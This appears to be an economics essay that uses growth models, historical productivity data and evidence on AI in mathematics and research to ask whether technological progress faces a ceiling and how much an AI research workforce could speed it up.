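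Machine learning could help with this kind of search. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) describes systems that predict which of a vast number of combinations are worth testing. One example is the company Atomwise, which uses deep learning to pick out molecules that might make safe and effective drugs. In the paper's growth model, a researcher with access to k pieces of knowledge can form 2^k combinations, most of them worthless. The share of all knowledge that one person can access falls as the total grows, and AI can help by widening that access and by predicting which combinations will be valuable. If discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, the model reduces to the familiar power-law equation.

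How much a good predictor helps depends on the distribution. Suppose an AI system can reject 99% of candidates before anyone tests them, and never rejects the best one. Each test is then equivalent to 100 random draws. With the thin tail, this adds 4.6 to A. With the fat tail, it multiplies A by about 4.6. In the bounded case, A after 1,000 tests is 0.99999 instead of 0.999.

These gains happen only once. After the system arrives, each doubling of A in the fat-tailed case still takes eight times as many draws as the last, so the system must keep getting better at prediction to keep offsetting the rising difficulty. A predictor that sometimes rejects the best candidate could do worse than blind search in the long run, because it might keep an unusual but excellent idea from ever being tested.

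### AI and the distance between ideas

AI might also change which combinations of ideas people try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose how distant the ideas they combine are. In the model, combining more distant ideas fails more often but yields a larger improvement when it succeeds. AI takes over some research tasks and raises the chance of success at every distance, with the largest proportional gain for distant combinations.

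As the automated share of research rises, companies may at first aim for more distant combinations and then, beyond some point, return to closer and safer ones. A company profits from an innovation only until a competitor replaces it, and AI helps competitors too. A successful distant combination also opens up more opportunities for competitors, which draws more companies into research and brings the replacement sooner. If distant successes opened no extra opportunities for competitors, more automation would always lead companies to aim for combinations at least as distant as before.

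A shift to closer combinations need not slow progress, because innovations may become frequent enough that knowledge grows faster even though each one is smaller. In some of the simulations, however, the distance falls fast enough that growth declines too. Bazzichi and colleagues contrast this with work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which the order is reversed. In that work, scientists first use moderately powerful AI to fill gaps in fields they already know well, and pursue more novel research only once AI is sufficiently capable.

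The evidence so far is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Hao and colleagues of natural-science papers since 1980. In it, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. In the search models, that could mean that scientists make more draws but the draws are more alike. Hill and Stein, by contrast, found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to proteins whose structures were already known.

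None of this modelling tests whether AI would run into a ceiling, because it assumes that good combinations never run out. In the long-run equilibrium that Bazzichi and colleagues study, a successful combination at a given distance always improves knowledge by the same percentage, and a constant number of research companies keeps succeeding at the same average rate. As in Romer's model, ideas therefore never become harder to find, and knowledge can grow forever. The model can still help show which combinations companies would choose to pursue with AI.

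## Whether past research data could reveal a ceiling

The growth models described so far have a ceiling only if the economist who built them put one in. Records of past research might show whether one belongs there. To see what such records would look like, we can again multiply Jones's equation by a factor that falls to zero at the ceiling, here called A*:

dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^(1−β) · (1 − A/A*)

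When A is 1% of A*, progress is 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling. It is 10% slower at 10% of A*, and half as fast at 50%.

If research effort grows just fast enough to offset rising difficulty, A follows an S-curve. It grows almost exponentially at first, roughly linearly around the halfway point, and then levels off towards A*. Data from only the first part of the curve would look like ordinary exponential growth.

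### The slowdown and the noise

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a small slowdown is hard to see. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) estimated from US data for 1890 to 2022 that annual growth in total factor productivity has a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points around its trend (this is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the growth equation). Averaging over many years reduces this variation, but only by a factor of the square root of the number of years.

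Suppose growth would be 2% a year without a ceiling. The table shows how many years of data researchers would need for the slowdown to reach twice the standard error of average growth, a common threshold for detecting an effect. The last two columns give the difficulty exponent they would measure near each level.

| A as a share of A* | Doublings left | Growth rate | Years of data needed | Exponent if β = 3 | Exponent if β = 0.2 |
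|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 1.98% | about 100,000 | 3.01 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8% | about 1,000 | 3.11 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.0% | about 40 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.2% | about 13 | 12 | 9.2 |

US growth has been steadier since the 1950s, which makes a ceiling a little easier to detect. Halving the noise would cut the years of data needed to a quarter, but that would still be about 250 years at 10% of the ceiling. The calculation also assumes we know how fast the economy would have grown without a ceiling, which depends on β, λ and the true amount of research effort, all of which are uncertain.

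The record can rule out a ceiling of this kind very near today's level. US productivity still grows by roughly 1% a year. If the ceiling were only 5% above today's level, it would be holding growth to about a twentieth of its normal rate, so productivity would grow by about 20% a year without it. No growth rate in the US record is close to that. But the record provides almost no evidence about whether there is a ceiling at ten or a hundred times today's level.

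A more abrupt ceiling would be even harder to detect in advance. If the factor were 1 − (A/A*)^10, progress would be only 0.1% slower at half the ceiling and 11% slower at 80% of it. Ord's general version allows for any such shape, with a damping term that starts near zero and eventually cancels all growth. We can't determine the right shape from past data, because the shapes differ mainly at levels nobody has reached.

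### A rising difficulty exponent

Growth can slow for many reasons, so a better sign of a ceiling would be a change in the difficulty exponent itself. In Jones's original equation with λ = 1, a 1% rise in A always lowers research productivity by about β percent. With the ceiling added, it lowers it by about

β + A / (A* − A)

percent. The second term is tiny at first and grows without limit as A approaches A*. A field nearing its ceiling should therefore show an exponent that rises as its technology improves.

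A ceiling would be easiest to detect in fields with a small β. At 10% of the ceiling, the exponent rises by 0.11 in every field. That is an increase of more than half for computer chips, where β is about 0.2, but it would be undetectable for corn, where β is 6 or 7.

Methods for such a test exist. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate idea production functions, from simple ratios and regressions to maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods, and try them on cases from total factor productivity to software. A researcher could add A* as one more quantity to estimate. But economists don't agree even on the value of a constant exponent. Jones and colleagues call estimates from R&D data "rather unstable", and their own results suggest a β of about 1 for the US economy, while the data of Bloom and colleagues give about 3. That difference is much larger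 than the effect of 0.11 that the test would need to detect.

US research productivity fell about 4.7-fold between the 1960s and the 1980s, then 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, according to decade averages from Bloom and colleagues. Total factor productivity rose by roughly 35% over the first interval and 25% over the second. As a rough estimate, the exponent relating the fall in research productivity to the rise in total factor productivity was therefore about 5 and then about 2. A ceiling should have made the exponent rise, but it fell. However, average growth over a single decade has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is about as large as growth itself in a slow decade. The fall in the exponent is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling, and a rise of the same size would also have been weak evidence for one.

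Even a clear rise in the exponent would not prove that a ceiling exists. In the thin-tailed search model from the previous section, idea quality has no maximum, yet the exponent is about A + 1 and so rises with A. The exponent also rises whenever someone measures a technology by the logarithm of a quantity that obeys Jones's equation.

### The choice of unit

Chess ratings are a logarithm of this kind. In the statistical model behind them, each player has a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A player's Elo rating rises by 400 points each time those odds rise tenfold. Ord notes that chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, and that people cite this as an example of merely linear progress. But the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

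Whether ideas get harder to find can even depend on the unit used to measure A. In the earlier example with β = 3, A³ equaled 1 plus total research effort. Someone who measured A³ instead of A would find that each unit of effort added the same amount, which corresponds to a β of 1. Someone who measured the exponential of A³ would find that each unit of effort added the same percentage, so β would be 0 and ideas would not be getting harder to find.

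This gives some reason to ask, as the economist Brad DeLong does in the Equitable Growth note, why proportional growth should be the benchmark. A technology's capability often has no natural unit, and in those cases β depends partly on an arbitrary choice of unit.

Whether a ceiling exists depends much less on the unit. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unbounded growth in either one implies unbounded growth in the other. Odds and Elo are similar, since a number and its logarithm go to infinity together. If chess strength has a ceiling on one scale, it has a ceiling on the other. Reliability and the average time between failures are not similar, because only the time between failures can grow without bound. A researcher who finds a ceiling on one measure can therefore infer one only for similar measures.

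Test scores for AI often mislead people in this way. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about the vertical axis of AI progress charts, points out that scores on a nearly solved test must rise more slowly because they can't pass 100%. This slowdown doesn't prove that AI progress is stalling. Chess odds have the opposite defect. The best programs would never lose to a human, so by the odds they are infinitely better, but the essay expresses reluctance to call them infinitely better at chess. A program that played perfectly would be at the ceiling of the game, and its record against humans would look much like that of today's programs.

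### Whether productivity grows in a straight line

Some economists think exponential growth was the wrong benchmark for productivity. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. In his data for 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's.

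His later work with Callum Jones and López-Salido found that if US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That gain was 2.5% growth at first, but only about half that 40 years later, when productivity had doubled. On this account, the slowdown in productivity growth needs no special explanation. When they fitted both models to the years up to 1983, the linear model predicted the next 36 years well, while the exponential one ended far too high.

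They also formally compared the two models, starting with 90% confidence in the exponential one. That confidence changed very little with data up to about the 1970s, but later data raised confidence in the additive model to nearly 100%. Forecasts from a quarterly survey of professional economists also fit the additive model better. In a newer version of the paper, Jones and colleagues more cautiously describe US growth as "conditionally additive".

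Critics have questioned how strong this evidence is. *Report likelihood ratios*, a LessWrong post, compared the two models on US data since 1954 and found that the additive (straight-line) model made the observed data about 50 times more probable. But US growth also became less volatile over that period. An additive model with noise of constant size captures this automatically, because the noise shrinks as a percentage of a growing total. When both models allowed volatility to change, the ratio fell from 50 to 1.56, enough to raise someone's confidence in the additive model from 50% to only 61%. Jones and colleagues later allowed for shifts in volatility and still found strong support for the additive model, though they used a longer series and judged the models by ten-year forecasts.

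The straight line also fails over longer periods. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, from The Roots of Progress, accepts it for recent decades but notes that growth over centuries has been much faster than linear. Philippon lets the line steepen around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He suggests that these breaks arrive at random, with a chance of 0.5% to 1% each year, but this doesn't explain why they have become larger and more frequent. For the long British record, the LessWrong author found that an exponential with the same number of breaks fitted far better than straight lines, but warns against trusting the exact ratio of 3,742.

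Additive growth has no ceiling, since a quantity that rises by 0.025 a year eventually passes any level. If Philippon is right, we should expect percentage growth to fall even in an economy without a ceiling. But research has become less productive even when gains are measured in absolute units, because US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the yearly gain has stayed about the same. Jones and colleagues accept that the additive model does not explain this decline.

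An S-curve fits the postwar data almost as well as a straight line does. One that grows 2.9% a year when far below its ceiling of 3.8 matches the line exactly in 1947, 1983 and 2019. In between, it is never more than about 2% away, which is less than a typical year's noise. The straight line rises forever, while the S-curve levels off 36% above its 2019 level. Yet even in 2050 the S-curve would be only about 7% below the line, a gap that three decades of random shocks could easily produce.

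So the growth record alone cannot rule out a ceiling as low as 36% above the present level. It doesn't favour one either, because the fit assumes that research effort would otherwise have kept growth at a constant 2.9%. A smooth curve fitted to past growth gives little evidence about where growth will end.

### Fields whose limits are known

In a few fields, we know the limit from theory and can ask whether the research record would have revealed it. The clearest case is error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a noisy channel. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, the maximum rate at which anyone can send information reliably. He also proved that codes can come as close to this rate as one likes, but his proof gave no practical way to build them.

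Engineers knew Shannon's limit, the ceiling on the rate of reliable communication, before they had made much progress towards it. According to *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015), the first two decades of coding research produced some of the field's most innovative ideas but no practical code that reached the limit. That did not happen until turbo codes in the 1990s. Costello and Forney report in *Channel Coding* that engineers eventually sent data reliably at rates within 1% of Shannon's limit.

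Sequential decoding, an early decoding method, becomes computationally infeasible above a rate called the cutoff rate, which is below the channel's capacity. An engineer who relied on this method and didn't know Shannon's theorem might have mistaken the cutoff rate for the limit for any method. The inventor of polar codes, a more recent method, started by looking for a way to raise the cutoff rate and ended up with codes that reach capacity.

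The unit matters here too. An engineer who moves from 10% below the limit to 1% below it raises the data rate by only a tenth, but reduces the remaining gap tenfold. The field looks nearly finished when progress is measured by the data rate, but the same step is one of its biggest successes when measured by the gap, which engineers can keep shrinking forever.

The limits on heat engines and solar cells also came from theory. Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. By the modern formula, an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it takes in into work. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated that a solar cell with a single light-absorbing junction can convert at most about a third of the energy in ordinary sunlight. Neither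 result required a record of how much research each improvement had taken.

In all three fields, people learned of the limit from theory, not from falling research productivity. These fields are a biased sample, because we can only make the comparison where someone has found a theory. Still, they suggest that good evidence for a ceiling looks like the work of Shannon and Carnot, who started from what any possible code or engine would have to do, including those nobody had yet invented.

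### One technology and technology as a whole

Solar cells also show that a limit on one technology need not apply to its successors. Shockley and Queisser calculated a limit for cells with a single junction. Engineers have passed it by stacking several junctions, each of which absorbs a different part of the spectrum, though these stacked cells have a higher limit of their own.

The same thing can happen across a whole economy. Suppose every technology follows an S-curve that levels off at ten times its starting level, and each successor starts where the last one stopped. Two technologies in a row give a hundredfold improvement, and three give a thousandfold. Researchers could measure a real ceiling in every technology and still find no ceiling overall. They would find an overall ceiling only if successors stopped arriving, or if each had less room to improve than the one before.

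Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain in American productivity more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, so both of their models' forecasts for the 1950s were much too low. No S-curve fitted to earlier data would have predicted this shift. The Roots of Progress links it to electrification, especially of factories, and its author asks why computers have not yet produced a similar break and whether the next one is late.

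In response to the argument about successors, Bloom and colleagues argued that research productivity has fallen for the whole economy too. Their answer holds even in the extreme case they consider, where no one can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that new technologies have kept research as productive as ever. It doesn't show whether there is a ceiling, because in their extreme case every product is at its own ceiling when someone invents it, while the number of possible products is unlimited. In that case, the 41-fold decline since the 1930s means that inventors need more research to expand the range of products by a given percentage, but it doesn't indicate how many products remain to be invented.

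Proving that technology as a whole has a ceiling would require an argument that covers every possible successor to current methods, as Shannon's theorem covers every possible code. A limit on one approach, like the cutoff rate in sequential decoding, would not be enough, however many researchers had reached it.

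## Whether ideas are hard in themselves or hard for human researchers

All the figures on research productivity so far measure research done by people. If part of the decline comes from the limits of human researchers, such as the years they need for training, that part might not apply to an AI system. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares research to a car that gets extra fuel without going faster. The car might be going uphill, or its engine might be wearing out. A new engine would solve only the second problem.

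Researchers have suggested several causes for the decline, and some would affect AI much more than others.

### Easy ideas go first

Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, an effect Charles Jones calls "fishing out". This would affect AI too, because nobody can discover penicillin again, and an AI system that starts work today starts from the same technology level, A, as human researchers and faces the problems they have failed to solve.

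People have already found the ideas that were easy for people to find. A proof that requires checking a million cases was infeasible by hand but became routine with computers. An AI system with different strengths might find ideas easy that people have long overlooked. After a burst of extra discoveries, it would use those up too, and ideas would again get harder to find. We can't tell how large the burst would be from the human record, which covers only what people looked for and how much effort the search took.

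### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles and Callum Jones) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008) that as knowledge accumulates, each new generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly, so each can do less alone and depends more on a team.

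This account fits data on inventors, whose age at first invention and team size both rise as knowledge grows. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) used the same mechanism to explain why doctorates take longer and academics collaborate more.

Longer training can't explain much of the decline by itself. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses five years out of 40, or an eighth of a career. Specialisation could matter more. If a project that one person used to manage now takes a team of four, research productivity has fallen by three quarters, even if each member works as well as that one person did. But newcomers don't have to learn everything their predecessors knew, because they can skip whatever later work has replaced.

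This explanation applies to AI less than the others do. A developer can train a model once and then run many copies with the same knowledge, so each new copy doesn't have to learn it again. The model also doesn't have to choose between specializing in chemistry and specializing in statistics. But it learns mainly from what people have written down, and scientists pass on a good deal of laboratory skill in person. A model that has read every paper in a field may also be poor at recognizing which papers' ideas are connected.

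### A larger and less able workforce

If the people best suited to research go into it first, a growing research sector has to recruit people who are less good at it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, tried to measure this effect in the United States, where the share of the labour force in research has tripled since the 1960s.

Ekerdt and Wu inferred the ability of American researchers since 1960 from their earnings, because nobody has tested it every year. Researchers' earnings became more unequal as the sector grew, as we would expect if less able people were joining. A second clue is that researchers who moved to other graduate jobs had earned 5.2% less than those who stayed, after adjustment for gender, race and Hispanic origin. Graduates who moved into research had earned 13.4% more than the colleagues they left behind. If people who switch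 are close to the borderline between the two kinds of work, the borderline researcher is less able than the average one.

Ekerdt and Wu then fitted a model in which people decide whether to go to college and, if they do, whether to become researchers. In the November 2024 version, the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mostly because college education expanded. The estimated fall was 60% in a May 2024 draft and is 52.6% for 1960 to 2021 in the latest appendix (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026). A variant that treats US-born and foreign-born workers separately, and starts in 1970, gives 37.6%.

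Other evidence also suggests this. Between two national surveys of young Americans, the aptitude scores of those who became scientists and engineers fell and grew more varied, while other workers' scores hardly changed. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for patent year. But Ekerdt and Wu warn that the later inventors may have been less experienced or faced a greater burden of knowledge.

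The estimate's main weakness is that it depends heavily on the growing inequality of earnings. If employers started paying more for the same differences in ability, earnings would spread out without any change in who became a researcher, and the model would exaggerate the fall. Ekerdt and Wu checked one alternative explanation, that older researchers' earnings reflected past successes, and found much the same trend among researchers aged 35 and under.

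Research productivity fell about eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, so even if researchers' average ability halved, a fourfold fall would remain to be explained. The effect on forecasts is larger, because ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising. Removing the fall in ability from the data lowers the estimate of the difficulty exponent, β. In the November 2024 version, this raises predicted long-run growth from roughly 0.6% a year to 1.1%, a factor of 1.85. The factor was 2.6 in the May draft, so the exact number deserves little weight.

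This problem doesn't carry over to AI, because every copy of a model is exactly as able as the first. The copies may duplicate each other's work, as people do, but a company can run a million of them without having to use less talented researchers.

### More ideas and less growth

Researchers might also be finding ideas as easily as ever while the economy gets less growth out of them. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues could not distinguish this from ideas becoming harder to find, because they measured ideas by the productivity growth that followed. Anything else that slows growth therefore shows up in their figures as a fall in research productivity.

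In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues examined the two steps separately. They matched patents to Census Bureau data on all private US companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. R&D spending in these data tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, much as Bloom and colleagues had found. But companies got more patents, citations and breakthrough patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar over time. A company that raised its R&D by 10% got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7% more by 2016.

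Earlier economists found the opposite partly because of the companies they studied. Fort and colleagues also find falling patents per R&D dollar among publicly listed companies, but those companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers, another common subject of such studies, saw their share of breakthrough patents fall from 73% to 12%.

Companies whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was at least as strong in the later years. But the growth not accounted for by patents fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues mention regulation and market structure among the things that could have held growth back. They also suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas, in which case ideas would be part of the problem.

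A patent is an imperfect unit, as they acknowledge. The ideas that matter most for growth may be unpatented, and those could be getting harder to find. The title also raises a difficulty, because patents per dollar can rise while the stock of patents grows more slowly. Suppose the same R&D budget produces 1,000 patents when 100,000 already exist, and later produces 2,000 when 400,000 exist. Patents per dollar have doubled, but the stock now grows by 0.5% instead of 1%. In Charles Jones's equation this happens whenever β is between 0 and 1. So if each patent adds the same amount to A, the results are hard to reconcile with a β of 3, but they don't show that β is zero.

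If Fort and colleagues are right about the cause, almost all of it would carry over to AI, because a rule that keeps a company from using a new idea applies whether a person or a machine thought of it. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that a large supply of AI researchers is what the economy needs if research itself is the constraint, but not if the constraint is something else. Nathan Goldschlag, one of the five economists on the Fort study, works for the group. Either way, the constraint is on economic growth, so science could advance quickly while measured productivity barely rose.

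### Reach and numbers

AI has an advantage over people on the human-specific causes discussed so far. But AI systems may have weaknesses of their own, and running more copies may not make up for them. Tadepalli compares a large group of first-year students with one leading researcher. The students can do far more work in total, but there may be problems that only the researcher can solve, however many students there are.

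Jones's equation has no place for this. It adds up research effort, S, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, propose a model that does. Ideas are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an AI agent picks faster and more cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Its reach is the share of apples, q, that it could ever pick. The share left on the tree is

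q · e^(−h − a) + (1 − q) · e^(−h)

where h is the amount of human picking and a is the amount of agent picking. Both reduce the low apples, in the first term. Only human picking reduces the high ones, in the second.

Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples and, for the same money, picks those five times as fast as people do. The table shows the share of apples left on the tree. With one unit of spending, people working alone can pick 63% of the apples.

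| Total spending | People only | Agents only | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | 82% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 units | 61% | 45% | 43% |
| 1 unit | 37% | 40% | 26% |
| 3 units | 5% | 40% | 4% |

The agents start much faster, but people overtake them after about 0.9 units. Extra agents then add almost nothing, because 40% of the apples are out of their reach. The cheapest plan is to spend the first 0.36 units on agents, which clears half the tree, and the rest on people. This saves about a third of a unit compared with using people throughout. The saving is permanent, but it doesn't grow, and people pick the remaining apples no faster than before. Another jump in progress requires building an agent that can reach higher.

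Cunningham and Shetty use this to explain how an agent can match a person on a short project without two agents matching two people. From a loose reading of the evidence up to March 2026, they estimate that an agent's improvements to an already well-optimised algorithm are worth about a week of professional work, though elsewhere they say about a month. Running the agent again doesn't add the same amount again.

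The share of apples left also corresponds to a technology level A in Jones's equation. In suitable units, A^β is minus the natural logarithm of that share. When people pick alone, the share left is e^(−h), so A^β equals h and grows without limit as they keep working. When agents pick alone, at least 40% of the apples always remain, so A^β has a ceiling of about 0.92.

The model assumes that people can reach every apple, but nobody knows whether they can. If they could reach only 90%, their progress would level off too, with A^β at 2.3. Their research productivity would fall towards zero, and they might well conclude that science was finished, even though a searcher with a longer reach could find more. So even clear evidence that human research had levelled off would not by itself establish a limit for AI, because people might have run out only of the ideas that people can find.

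Cunningham and Shetty leave out some things that would help the agents. People use AI to speed up their own work, and a human discovery may bring new apples within an agent's reach. The boundary between problems an agent can and cannot solve may also be less sharp than in the model. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt could solve it eventually, but the attempts would cost so much that the problem would be out of reach in practice.

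Their evidence comes mostly from the optimisation of computer programs. In one public contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a training method invented by people, cut the time by 21%. Two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%, using standard tricks such as faster library functions. The comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because Muon arrived in October 2024, when there was much more time left to save. In another case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his own training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them, though he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

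### Problems that mathematicians left open

Mathematics provides a more direct test, because it has lists of problems that people have tried and failed to solve. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao, also a mathematician, as saying that people using AI have solved about fifty and that about six hundred remain unsolved. He describes AI as "systematically exploring this long tail and knocking off the easiest of the problems".

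Tao compares the tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. When people set them loose among the walls of a mountain range, the machines soon cleared the lowest ones. He thinks they may clear a few more with the next big advance in the models. But the machines either clear a wall or fail, and they have been bad at the partial progress that mathematicians use to work their way up the higher ones.

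Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiled 68 open Erdős problems as part of its FrontierMath benchmark. AI solved two of them on a fixed budget, and reportedly five across a range of attempts that cost more than $220,000 in total, or over $44,000 per solution. Spending more evidently helped, so the fixed budget limited the systems to some extent. But 63 problems remained unsolved, and we can't tell from two totals whether ten times the money would have solved twenty more or none.

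These results show that AI can solve some problems that people had not solved. They are weaker evidence about problems that people found hard. A problem can stay open for fifty years because hundreds of mathematicians failed at it, or because hardly anyone tried. AI would probably do best on the neglected problems, where it mainly makes up for a shortage of human attention.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection of results alongside its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection contains 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model OpenAI had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI accepts that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

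Some of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, so their reasoning is very unlikely to be wrong, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the paper's claim. The others need ordinary expert review, which can take months for a difficult paper, and mathematicians have only just received them.

They include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, for a special class of geometric objects. If experts confirm results of that kind, it will be hard to maintain that AI solves only problems that people neglected. The total of 722 is less informative, because it depends on how many problems OpenAI gave the model and how much it spent. To test whether the newer model can solve harder problems than an older one, someone would have to give the older model the same problems and budget. If the older model still failed on most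 of them, the newer model's success would be due to greater ability.

### From proofs to open-ended research

AI did worse on research without a precise target. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

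The agents could do the engineering, so their weakness was presumably in deciding what to try and interpreting the results. But two cases is a very small sample, and the judges may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. AI companies have also released stronger models since. The experiment is evidence of what two models could do in mid-2026, and it doesn't establish a lasting limit on AI.

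Evidence from the natural sciences is less direct. In a *Nature* study, Hao and colleagues found that topics narrowed by about 5% among scientists who use AI. This could mean that AI is useful only in some parts of science and that scientists move towards those parts. It could also mean that scientists choose topics with plentiful data because they can publish there quickly. The papers studied go back to 1980, so many of the tools were nothing like today's AI agents, and people were choosing the topics. A small narrowing under those conditions is poor evidence about what AI could find if it chose its own topics.

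Mathematics may be an unusually favourable field for AI. Its problems are stated exactly, nearly everything a solver needs is written down, and a computer can easily check a formal proof. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to struggle more where feedback is slow and expensive. Their example is the initial training of large AI models, where a change that works in a small test may fail at full scale, and a full-scale test is very expensive.

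Ideas in much laboratory science are slow to test. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug slows a disease may have to wait years for a clinical trial, and the result may still be ambiguous. An AI system could propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, perhaps including one that no person would have thought of. But unless it can predict which one works, people have to test them, and the best one may go unrecognised for as long as if a person had proposed it.

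## How much faster a large AI workforce could do science

If AI systems could do every kind of research that people do, anyone with enough chips could add researchers far faster than universities can train them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that this could raise research output by much more than rising difficulty lowers it.

We can use Jones's growth equation to calculate the size of the effect in a simple case. Here, AI multiplies research effort, S, by a fixed factor K on a single day, and the AI systems never improve themselves. Without AI, research effort would have stayed constant.

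### The same path in less time

With constant human effort, the integrated equation for the technology level, A, becomes

A^β = A₀^β + βδ · S^λ · t

where t is the number of years since the start. If AI raises effort from S to KS, it becomes

A^β = A₀^β + βδ · K^λ · S^λ · t

The only change is that K^λ now multiplies t. AI therefore follows the same path that people would have followed, but covers K^λ years of it in every calendar year. The time it needs to reach any target level, A₁, is

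t = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (βδ · K^λ · S^λ)

People working without AI would need K^λ times as long to reach the same target, whatever the value of β. A larger β increases the time needed to reach a distant target by the same proportion for people and for AI, so it doesn't affect the speed-up.

The result also holds without Jones's power law, as long as the pace of progress is S^λ multiplied by something that depends only on A. This includes the version of the equation with a ceiling, where AI would never pass the ceiling but would reach every level below it K^λ times sooner. A huge speed-up is therefore compatible with a low ceiling.

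Rising difficulty matters much more for how far ahead AI puts science on a given date. After a long time, the starting level makes little difference, and A with AI is about K^(λ/β) times what it would have been without AI. When β is large, even an enormous workforce adds only a few doublings of A.

### A thousand times the effort

Let K be 1,000 and β be 3. If λ is 1, meaning no work is duplicated, AI makes a century's progress in about five weeks. If λ is 0.5, the speed-up is the square root of 1,000, or about 32, and the same progress takes about three years. In the long run, the technology level is 10 times higher than without AI in the first case and about 3 times higher in the second.

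The table shows the level of A in the earlier example, where A starts at 1 and people raise it by 1% in the first year.

| Years of research | People only | With AI, λ = 0.5 | With AI, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 31 |

With λ = 1, AI takes one year to reach the level that people reach after a thousand. But the growth rate of A falls quickly, from 32% a year at the end of the first year to 3.3% after ten years and 0.33% after a hundred, when the rate with people working alone would have been 0.25%. As with any one-off increase in research effort, the boost to growth fades unless the workforce keeps expanding.

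These figures come from a model and are not forecasts. They assume a thousandfold increase in the research workforce overnight, which no one expects. US research effort has risen only 23-fold since the 1930s, so applying a constant λ to a thousandfold jump extrapolates far beyond the data. The comparison also overstates AI's advantage by assuming that human effort would otherwise stay constant. If it instead grew by 3% a year, people would do as much research in the next century as in 636 years at constant effort, and AI would need almost eight months to match it instead of five weeks.

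### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known estimate of this kind uses a growing AI workforce. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They use Jones's equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, both from Bloom and colleagues. In their baseline, human research effort grows by 4% a year and technology (A) by 1.25%, which multiplies A by about 3.5 over a century.

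For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because some of the extra work duplicates other work. Effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because problems also get harder ten times as fast. After ten years, effort is about 620 times its original level. If effort rises smoothly instead, with no initial jump, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it has to double roughly every year, or increase about a thousandfold over the decade.

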